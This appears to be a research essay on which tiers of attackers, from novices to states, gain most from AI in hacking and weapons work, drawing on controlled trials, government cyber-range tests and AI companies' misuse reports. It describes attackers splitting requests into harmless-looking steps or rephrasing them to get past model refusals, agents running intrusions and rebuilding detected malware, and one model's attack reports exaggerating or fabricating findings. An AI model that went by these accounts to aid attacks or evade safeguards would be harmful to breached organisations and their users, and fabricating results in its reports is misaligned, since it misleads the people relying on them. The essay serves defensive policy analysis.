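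Open weights are almost free to copy but cost money to run, so states' advantage in capacity should be larger for a released AI model than for a leaked exploit, but smaller than for drones.

Physical goods also give authorities more opportunities to interfere than software does. Rassler describes how investigators used the serial numbers of captured Islamic State drones to trace some of the sellers. In December 2015, an American strike killed one of the two brothers who were buying equipment for the group, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates. This damaged the purchasing network, although the group's largest drone campaign came later. Once software leaks, there is usually no supplier whose arrest would stop further copying.

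Drones must also reach the target. Ukraine said it had smuggled 117 drones into Russia months before its attack on military sites there on 1 June 2025. Pilots need practice, and someone has to store explosives without being caught. A well-organised cartel can do all of this, but the difficulty probably deters many people who would download a hacking tool.

Copying a design can take considerable work even for a state. Anthropic found that a Russian-linked espionage group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built and where its parts came from. Tactics spread much more easily because they can be shared through videos, though an attacker still needs the parts. *On the Horizon*, a study of what the war in Ukraine means for terrorism, argues that changes in drones and their parts keep making larger, faster and longer-range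 attacks easier.

Defence also differs because drones have no equivalent of a software fix, although makers can restrict where their products fly. During the battle for Mosul, the anti-Islamic State coalition tried to cover the city with a no-fly zone for commercial drones. The Islamic State reportedly found workarounds, though Rassler could not tell whether they worked. Most other defences, such as jammers, have to be bought and installed place by place, so an army can protect its most important bases but not every village.

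### AI and the software inside weapons

Even when drones are cheap, few people can write software for them, but AI might relieve that shortage. ADF Magazine quotes an analyst who thinks AI lets people adapt a shop-bought drone without being technical experts. If he is right, low-tier actors could gain much more from drones in future than they have so far.

The cases Anthropic described in September 2026 fit the middle tier better. The company reported six operations in which people used its Claude models for work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved developing software for weapons, all by actors who already had the hardware and relevant expertise. They used Claude to do work that would otherwise have needed more programmers.

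In one of these operations, which began in mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones that could choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real electronic boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew. Anthropic judged that the team were freelancers who did civilian and military work and had ties to a regional university. They claimed to have funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim was true, the state was paying a middle-tier team to develop a capability for it and would share the gain.

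In another case, a user in China who claimed to lead a three-person team gathered public information on foreign microwave weapons, including one meant to stop drone swarms, and prepared briefings for senior officials. The remaining cases involved other weapons or buying goods for Russian defence customers.

The group in Yemen was working on rockets and missiles rather than drones, but its case helps show how groups absorb a new capability. It used several copies of Claude in place of a team of engineers, and Anthropic blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. AI evidently saved the group a lot of labour but did not make up for everything it lacked.

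Six cases are too few to rank the tiers. Anthropic also chose them because they were notable, so a novice who asked for help with a drone and made no progress would probably not be among them. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to each operation, but the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

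## Does AI help novices more than skilled attackers in controlled tests?

In a controlled experiment, researchers give the same task to people with and without AI and record how everyone does. The results include the people AI fails to help, whom a company's selection of notable cases leaves out. Researchers can then compare how much AI helps beginners and skilled people. If beginners gain more, the gap between the two groups narrows, which is called skill levelling. If release mainly helps attackers with few resources, these experiments should show skill levelling.

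### The RAND trial

The most direct test so far is a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI, and a control group could not. Some participants were novices, and others were "technical", a few of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The study was about less-skilled attackers, so it compared the low tier with, at best, the lower end of the middle tier.

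The AI group used chatbots from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Three were full attack chains, in which a participant must complete a series of steps to reach the goal.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants who finished by 5. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

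The estimates suggesting skill levelling were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced them. For a rough calculation, suppose the 157 people fell into four equal groups of about 39 (novice or technical, with or without AI) and about half of each group finished. The margin of error on each gain would be about 22 points, so an observed gain of 18 points would be compatible with no real gain. The margin on the difference between the two gains would be about 31 points, and the observed difference was 13. A trial would need roughly 900 people to bring that margin down to 13 points. The result is therefore equally weak evidence that novices gain more and that AI did not help.

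Another problem with the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, and their times would make the AI group's average slower. If so, AI saved novices more time than the figure of 2.2 suggests.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. "Execution" uplift would have made them better at every step. In the formula for expected harm, onboarding uplift would mainly raise the number of attempts, because people who would have quit in the first hour keep going. This fits the idea that release creates new attackers better than the idea that it makes novices formidable.

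Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. Technical participants may find it easier than novices to rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking parts, so refusals could have hidden some of the uplift that novices would get from a model without safeguards.

### Why a model's success is not a novice's success

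A "script kiddie" is a low-skill attacker who runs other people's code. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for a 2026 workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference, presents a test based on what such a person might realistically try. The test has eight cheap tasks that cover five tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers broke each task into small steps that look harmless on their own, and experts checked that the steps were feasible.

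The researchers then gave the steps to ten models from mid-2025. The models rarely refused, even when they identified the danger in a separate test, and most of them wrote complete, working code. But producing the step-by-step plan took expertise. A novice would have to work out the steps, ask for each one, run the code in the right place and notice when it had failed.

The study also included 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two steps. The code group got further on seven of the eight tasks. A separate task-by-task analysis estimated a 59% chance that a random novice with the code would beat a random novice without it, where 50% would mean no effect. That result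 was not statistically significant, because its interval ran from 46% to 72%.

Among participants who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps weaker performers most. But some of the gain may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly once are partly unlucky and tend to do better next time whatever help they get. The study also included only novices, so it compares weak beginners with strong beginners, not with skilled attackers such as ransomware gangs.

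### Why skill levelling can vanish on hard tasks

When a chatbot's script fails, a technical user can often see that it was written for a different version of the software and fix it. A novice who can't diagnose the problem can paste the error message back into the chatbot. This often works for a single step, but in a long attack one unnoticed mistake can make all the later work useless. In Hamin and Scott's exercises, novices missed such errors.

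A hypothetical example illustrates how much the length of an attack matters. Suppose every step must succeed, and a novice gets each step right 60% of the time and a technical person 90%. A chatbot halves each person's failure rate, raising their success rates to 80% and 95% per step. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out the steps itself, succeeds on 97% of steps whoever runs it.

| Chance of finishing | 3-step attack | 20-step attack |
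|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 22% | Less than 0.01% |
| Novice with chatbot | 51% | 1% |
| Technical person alone | 73% | 12% |
| Technical person with chatbot | 86% | 36% |
| Either of them with agent | 91% | 54% |

On the short attack, the chatbot adds 30 percentage points to the novice's chance of success and 13 to the technical person's, which narrows the gap between them (skill levelling). On the long attack, it adds about 1 point for the novice and 24 for the technical person, so the gap widens. The novice's chance on the long attack still rises about 300-fold, though the novice fails 99 times in 100 even with the chatbot.

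The RAND trial's results fit the left-hand column and the novice half of the right-hand column. They cannot show whether skilled people gain more on long attacks, because the trial's technical participants, like its novices, almost never finished the harder chains.

How well novices do depends on the kind of flaw they exploit as well as the length of the attack. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* notes that AI-generated attacks often use known flaws, which take less precision to exploit than unknown ones. Novices can therefore do reasonably well against a company that has neglected its updates without being a threat to a well-defended one.

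Experiments in biology show a similar split. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. However, Scale Labs and its partners found that novices with AI consistently beat an internet-only group on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

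The likely explanation is that a model's answer completes most of a task done on a computer, while someone still has to do laboratory work by hand. The novices in RAND's trial were held back partly because they had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves. Hacking happens on computers, so an AI system can in principle do all of it.

### What changes when an agent does the work

Once a user sets a goal, an AI agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next by itself. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the earlier trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They report that it solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The human participants in the trial had eight hours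 and mostly failed the harder challenges.

The researchers ran the agent themselves and stepped in when a process hung, and no novices took part, so this was not a second trial. In at least one case, a model also saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Even so, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, and it is hard to see which part of the work would stop a determined beginner.

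The retest also shows how quickly experiments with people go out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and models released that spring exceeded the trend. The newest chatbots in RAND's trial were about nine months old when RAND published its results, long enough for almost two doublings at the estimated rate.

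AISI also tests AI agents without human participants, on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without any login details and has to find flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete the attack.

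AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help.

| Model | Range | Runs completed | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
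| Kimi K3, open weights | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the network. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a novice using the public versions would not get the same help. For now, the agents a novice can run without restrictions are weaker than the best ones. In July 2026, before Kimi K3's weights came out, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*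 estimated that these models were four to seven months behind.

If an agent can do the whole task, the user's budget starts to matter more than the user's skill. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND's lowest level of attacker, one person with $1,000, could pay for five such runs. AISI also found that agents tend to get further on its ranges when they have more tokens, the units of text that users pay a model to read and write. A richer attacker can therefore buy better results as well as more attempts, so attackers remain unequal even when they don't need skill.

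Real attackers have begun to use AI for this kind of work. Anthropic reports that AI now carries out technical tasks inside breached networks for less sophisticated actors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has observed an increase in these attacks since September.

### Where skill probably still matters

Cyber ranges are easier than real networks in ways that affect some tiers more than others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of the Zero Energy test. No security team was watching, the network was smaller than most companies', and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

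The Last Ones has no active defenders either, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. This models a ransomware attack on a small firm reasonably well, since the attacker needs only a few hours before revealing the attack, but it models espionage poorly, since an intruder may want to stay hidden for a year. Success on these ranges is therefore better evidence about low-tier and middle-tier crime than about the operations that take up most of the top tier's effort.

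Anterola and colleagues use the 32-step range as a proxy for what AI can do in an attack, and warn that it does not directly estimate the success of real cybercrime. Their model gives attackers of every tier the same chance of completing a given step. That is a fair simplification when an AI agent carries out the whole attack, but it would have been wrong for the chatbots in RAND's trial. The model also leaves out choosing a victim and turning the access into money or intelligence, which someone still has to do and which organised groups do much better than beginners.

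The hardest technical work is also still beyond some very capable agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some of these challenges require the model to discover a new flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of those rated "elite". An expert working with the model might solve some of the elite challenges, while a novice would add little. If so, the model would help skilled attackers but not novices with the hardest work.

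### What a trial with top-tier experts would add

No published trial seems to have included attackers as skilled as those who work for the most capable states. The closest is *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), for which Meta recruited 62 of its employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 technical people without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and Meta's model Llama 3 405B. The model is long out of date, so the study's design is now more interesting than its results. Everyone used the AI second, so the effects of practice or tiredness could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Participants also reported their own level of experience, and a corporate security expert may not be as skilled as a state hacking team.

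A better trial would give the same tasks to novices, ordinary professionals and elite attackers, with and without an agent, and would also run the agent alone. The most useful comparison would be between elite attackers with an agent and the agent alone. If they did equally well, skill would no longer matter on those tasks, and novices would gain most because they started lowest. If the elite attackers with an agent did much better, they would keep their lead and might extend it.

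The tasks would have to be much harder than those in RAND's trial, because an expert can't improve on the result when an agent solves Zero Energy every time. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

The trial should also measure how many targets each person can attack at once. If AI lets an expert supervise twenty agents attacking twenty networks, but doesn't raise the expert's success rate, a test that gives each person one network would show no uplift. States are the most likely to gain in this way, so a trial that didn't measure it would overstate how much novices gain relative to experts. State hackers would be difficult to recruit. An intelligence agency could run the experiment on its own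 staff, but it would have good reasons to keep the results secret.

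## What do records of real AI misuse show about each tier?

State hackers are unlikely to take part in a trial, but some of them use commercial AI models, and the companies running those models can see their requests. Companies ban such users when they catch them and publish part of what they learn. These records describe real attackers and victims, but they have no control group, so they are much better evidence of what people did with AI than of what they would have done without it.

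### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the paper includes only those with enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts:

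- how threatening the actor is
- how much the model contributed to the harm the actor asked for
- how much harm followed, or could have followed

Risk formulas usually multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add theirs so that the score includes two kinds of user that multiplication would miss. One is an inexperienced person who makes a working attack tool while experimenting, with no clear intent to harm anyone. The other is a criminal who has built malware but has no known victim. The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

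The score does not measure uplift either. In an invented example, each of the three parts is worth up to about 33 points. An elite hacker who uses AI to tidy up a script might get 30 for threat, 5 for the model's contribution and 25 for harm. A novice whose malware came entirely from AI might get 5, 30 and 25. Both score 60, although AI helped the novice far more.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this is partly because attackers were using AI for more dangerous tasks. Use of AI to look for user accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9%, while use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6%. More users with low or moderate skill were using a model inside a live network. The NCSC's January 2024 forecast that AI would not help the low tier move through a network now looks too cautious.

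Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's models improved over the same year, and the study does not separate these causes. Using AI deep inside networks was still uncommon. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used AI to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement. Those 54 scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

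The finding most relevant to the tiers is that skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score and compared it with the remaining components. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.08, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Skill also made little difference to the range of methods. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled.

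This fits the idea that AI can do much of the technical work regardless of the user's skill. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, an agent, whereas the novices in RAND's trial had only chatbots. But the correlation is still positive, though weak, meaning that skilled users tended to score somewhat higher, so it does not show that novices gained most.

The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation. A novice who asks one suspicious question and gives up leaves too little detail to analyse, so the novices in the sample are probably more persistent and successful than most novices. That makes them look more like the experts.

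### What state-linked groups gained

The highest-scoring actor in the study was a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, which scored the maximum of 100. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025.

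Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At that rate, one reviewer could in principle oversee about two dozen such jobs at once.

The hackers relied mostly on open-source tools and had little custom malware. A leading cyber power could have carried out the same attacks with more people, so AI mainly added scale and speed. The hackers also had to check Claude's output, because its reports often exaggerated findings and sometimes included fabricated ones, such as passwords that did not work. Experienced staff can do this checking much more easily than novices, which is one reason to doubt that an unskilled group would have got the same results from the same model.

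Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, the Russian-linked espionage group that stole the software for a drone's vision system also took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. To reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels.

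This group used AI at every stage, but the clearest gain was speed. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Spies have always been able to replace malware that defenders discover, but the work took time, so detection slowed them down. Anthropic thinks that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, replace its tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them.

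The case also weakens the premise that states already have whatever a company releases. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, one of the best-known Russian espionage groups. If an equally good Russian model had been available to the group, it would presumably have used that, since an American company could watch what it did with Claude.

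### What criminals, students and a hacktivist gained

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates using Claude. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

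These criminals already knew how to steal data and demand money for it, so AI mainly let them do it faster and to more victims. Carlini and colleagues expected cheap labour to help a capable gang in much the same way. AI also seems to have given the affiliates some new ability. They often did not understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the model.

A group in Changsha, China, is harder to place in a tier. At least two of its members were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

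The students also used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock. One automated process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them on its own test machines. A few students would probably have struggled to do this without AI, so Claude seems to have given them a new ability as well as saving them labour. But they were trained, and Anthropic describes the operation as espionage. Some of the public material they collected matched state intelligence priorities, so the students may not have been the only ones to benefit.

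The best evidence of a gain for the low tier comes from a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and used it successfully on at least four sites.

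The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other sources and built a dark web search service that let users look up people connected to the targeted political movement by name. Many hacktivists have published stolen files, but building a search service from so many sources would normally take several people with different skills.

| Attackers | Tier | Some known results | What AI mainly added |
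|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Top | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Scale and speed |
| Russian-linked espionage group | Top | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records | Speed and scale |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Middle | Data from about 200 customers of one software company | Scale and speed, with some new ability |
| Chinese undergraduates and associates | Low or middle | About 50 targets; over a dozen possible zero-days in a month | New ability and scale |
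| Lone hacktivist | Low | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | New ability and scale |

Anthropic does not rank these gains, so the last column is a judgement based on its descriptions. AI seems to have given more new abilities to attackers with fewer people, and more capacity to those with established teams. This supports the common argument if gain means relative improvement, but not the idea that release gives states nothing.

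The criminals may have affected the most people. Besides the 200 customers, ShinyHunters affiliates stole data from thousands of organisations that used another software company. They also got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic does not estimate the damage in any of the five cases, and a few stolen military emails could matter more than a million passenger records.

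Anthropic goes further and concludes that AI has made attackers' abilities more equal, and that intent now distinguishes state groups from criminals better than sophistication does. These attackers did use similar methods, and each ran many attacks with few people. But the Russian-linked group patiently went through hotel Wi-Fi companies to reach particular guests, and presumably had analysts who could use what it stole. Anthropic also notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them, and organised groups should still do all of that better than a beginner.

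### What Google and OpenAI found

In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to become more productive at researching targets, tricking people and writing malware. By May, Google's threat intelligence team was describing a shift to using AI on an "industrial scale". Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the May findings included the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

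In September, Google reported on misuse of its own Gemini models and of other companies' tools. One attacker seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a team of AI agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of passwords and other credentials. CyberInsider reports that building and launching the operation took less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) says the attacker compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

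As in the ShinyHunters cases, AI added speed and scale. The headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, makes a stronger claim. "Reach" is a reasonable word, since a small group can now attack as many organisations as a state could, but this doesn't mean the group can get into the same well-defended ones.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thinks the operations of almost all attackers "have benefited" from AI. If he is right, researchers can no longer infer much about a group's tier from whether it uses AI, and they need to look at what the group does with it. Google's November report describes attackers increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous teams of agents.

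Stolen access complicates the argument that states gain most because they can afford more computing. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that attackers are stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing. The hacktivist Anthropic described ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access, and ShinyHunters affiliates used their victims' AI accounts to attack others. Criminals can run many copies of a model at their victims' expense, at least until someone notices, but a state with its own data centres can run them for as long as it likes.

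OpenAI's latest misuse report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Russian operatives ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. Local employees wrote much of the centre's published research, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operatives used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as making fake leaked documents. ChatGPT saved some labour, but the Russian operation depended on money and staff.

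Anthropic's influence cases show why AI-generated text may help small actors less than it seems, because it doesn't give them the audience that a state broadcaster has. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but most of the content Anthropic identified attracted little attention. Across Anthropic's nine cases, state media, including radio and television, carried the material that reached the largest genuine audiences.

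OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity fitted Chinese intelligence requirements and that used AI for help with phishing and writing scripts. Their use of AI was much more modest than that of the Chinese campaign Anthropic had detected only weeks earlier, so two groups serving the same state can differ greatly in how much they use the same technology.

### Three views of who gains most

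CrowdStrike judges that moderately resourced actors benefit most, and CSIS agrees. This judgement is based partly on cases involving attackers with more and fewer resources. At the top tier, the Russian military hacking group Fancy Bear built AI into a piece of malware, but CSIS cites CrowdStrike's assessment that this did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. At the bottom tier, two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that came from the same AI tool, and their makers apparently did not notice the flaws or could not fix them.

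In two middle-tier cases that CSIS describes, the attackers knew enough to use AI well but had too few people for the work. In the first, North Koreans use false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. AI helps them disguise their faces in video interviews, manage several accounts and do the work itself, so one person can hold three or four jobs at once. In the second, a single capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies while directing every stage.

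CSIS's claim that AI has only refined what Russia and China could already do is the weakest part of its view. The claim fairly describes the Chinese campaign and the Russian-linked group's automated malware, but a refinement that lets one person supervise two dozen attacks is a large gain in capacity. CSIS also wrote before Anthropic published the Russian case.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked at the people who discuss cybercrime online. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. The researchers were interested in two ways in which AI could change cybercrime:

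- In a "Stand-Alone Complex", one person automates the work of a whole criminal gang.
- In "Vibercrime", chatbots make it easier for beginners to start, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

The records show little sign of widespread disruption. Offenders who could already program used AI mostly for ordinary software work, such as checking errors or looking up commands. Novices found it less useful than the ready-made scripts already available on forums. AI had a greater effect in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

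Ready-made tools explain much of this result. Code from a chatbot adds less for a novice who can already download Mirai or rent a botnet than for one who would have to write malware from scratch. Hughes and colleagues also argue that beginners want company and status as well as knowledge, which they get from other hackers. Competition also limits growth, because many offenders automating the same scheme compete for the same victims, as Mirai's operators competed for the same devices.

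The researchers also found evidence that the safeguards on mainstream models were limiting harm. If so, the results for novices might differ with an open-weight model without safeguards.

*Frontier AI is empowering the least capable cyber actors*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives a third view. It says that the least capable attackers gain most and that the implications for top-tier hackers are less clear. AISI's and RAND's tests of agents make the claim about the least capable attackers plausible, and the uncertainty about top-tier hackers is reasonable given the lack of trials with them.

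### Why the three views differ

The two findings cover different people. Hughes and colleagues left out states and serious organised crime groups, so their "skilled" offender may be a lone programmer who sells tools on a forum, while CrowdStrike's middle group includes Akira and North Korea. The findings are compatible if AI most helps people with enough skill to check its work but too few staff to do everything without it. That could describe both a skilled forum user and a North Korean IT worker, even though the first might belong to the low tier and the second to the middle.

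| | Who it covers | Date | Evidence | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Underground forum users | Published March 2026 | What people discuss and adopt | Already skilled offenders |
| CSIS | Criminals and states that security firms track | After April 2026, with much evidence from 2025 | Expert judgement of observed attacks | Middle tier |
| Guru and colleagues | Accounts that Anthropic banned | March 2025 to March 2026 | A risk score | No strong relationship with skill |
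| Anthropic's September report | Notable operations using Claude | December 2025 to August 2026 | What each operation achieved | Gains in every tier |

Averages and exceptions can also give opposite impressions of the same group. Suppose 1,000 novices on a forum try to use AI for hacking. 980 fail and return to ready-made scripts, while 20 break into a company. A researcher who reads the forum would correctly conclude that AI helps most novices very little. An AI company that investigates successful attacks would see only the 20 and correctly conclude that novices can now do serious harm. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs both findings, because 20 new attackers could cause a lot of damage even if the average novice gains almost nothing.

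Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, so their data cannot include most of the operations in Anthropic's September report. The French-speaking hacktivist, who ran intrusions, software development and publication alone, looks a lot like their Stand-Alone Complex. One such person does not show that forum users in general have changed, but the technology changed quickly, and the study's finding about novices may not hold for those using the agents of late 2026. Its point about company and status depends less on the quality of the model and could last longer.

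Finally, the three views rest on different meanings of "gain". Irregular's fits relative improvement, since someone who could not attack at all has the most room to improve. CrowdStrike's fits absolute improvement in the number or quality of attacks. Hughes and colleagues mainly asked whether AI was disrupting the business of cybercrime, which might not happen even if thousands of offenders each saved an hour a day. None of the three estimated the total harm that AI added in each tier.

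### What company records miss

Anthropic chose its September hacking cases and the weapons cases in the same report because they were notable, so they probably exaggerate how much AI helps each tier. The number of cases in each tier is uninformative for the same reason. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That total depends on what OpenAI found and chose to report, as well as on what attackers were doing.

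An AI company sees only part of an attacker's operation, even when it catches the attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers combine AI with other tools and sometimes use several models for different stages. The operator who breached the Mexican agencies used products from two companies, so neither company's records would show everything that AI contributed. Google has a wider view because its reports also draw on breach investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. But organisations have to notice an attack before they can ask anyone to investigate it, and skilled spies try to avoid being noticed.

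The largest gap in these records is probably in the top tier, states. A state can run an open-weight model, or one of its own, on computers that no AI company can monitor. Criminals can do this too, but a state is more likely to have the hardware, the engineers and a strong reason for secrecy. None of the intrusions described here is attributed to the United States or its allies, which have some of the world's most capable hacking agencies. AI companies' misuse reports are therefore poor evidence of what those agencies gain.

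But a state group that does use a commercial model may be more likely to appear in a report than an ordinary fraudster, because companies may investigate suspected state groups especially closely and share what they find with governments. If a company found half of the state groups on its service but only a twentieth of the petty criminals, 10 known groups and 50 known criminals would mean 20 actual groups and 1,000 actual criminals. Nobody can work out the true proportions without knowing how often a company misses each kind of user.

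The September cases also provide little evidence about the most capable models. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The company credits safeguards with greatly reducing those models' ability to do harmful cyber work. A release without such safeguards could have different effects on each tier.

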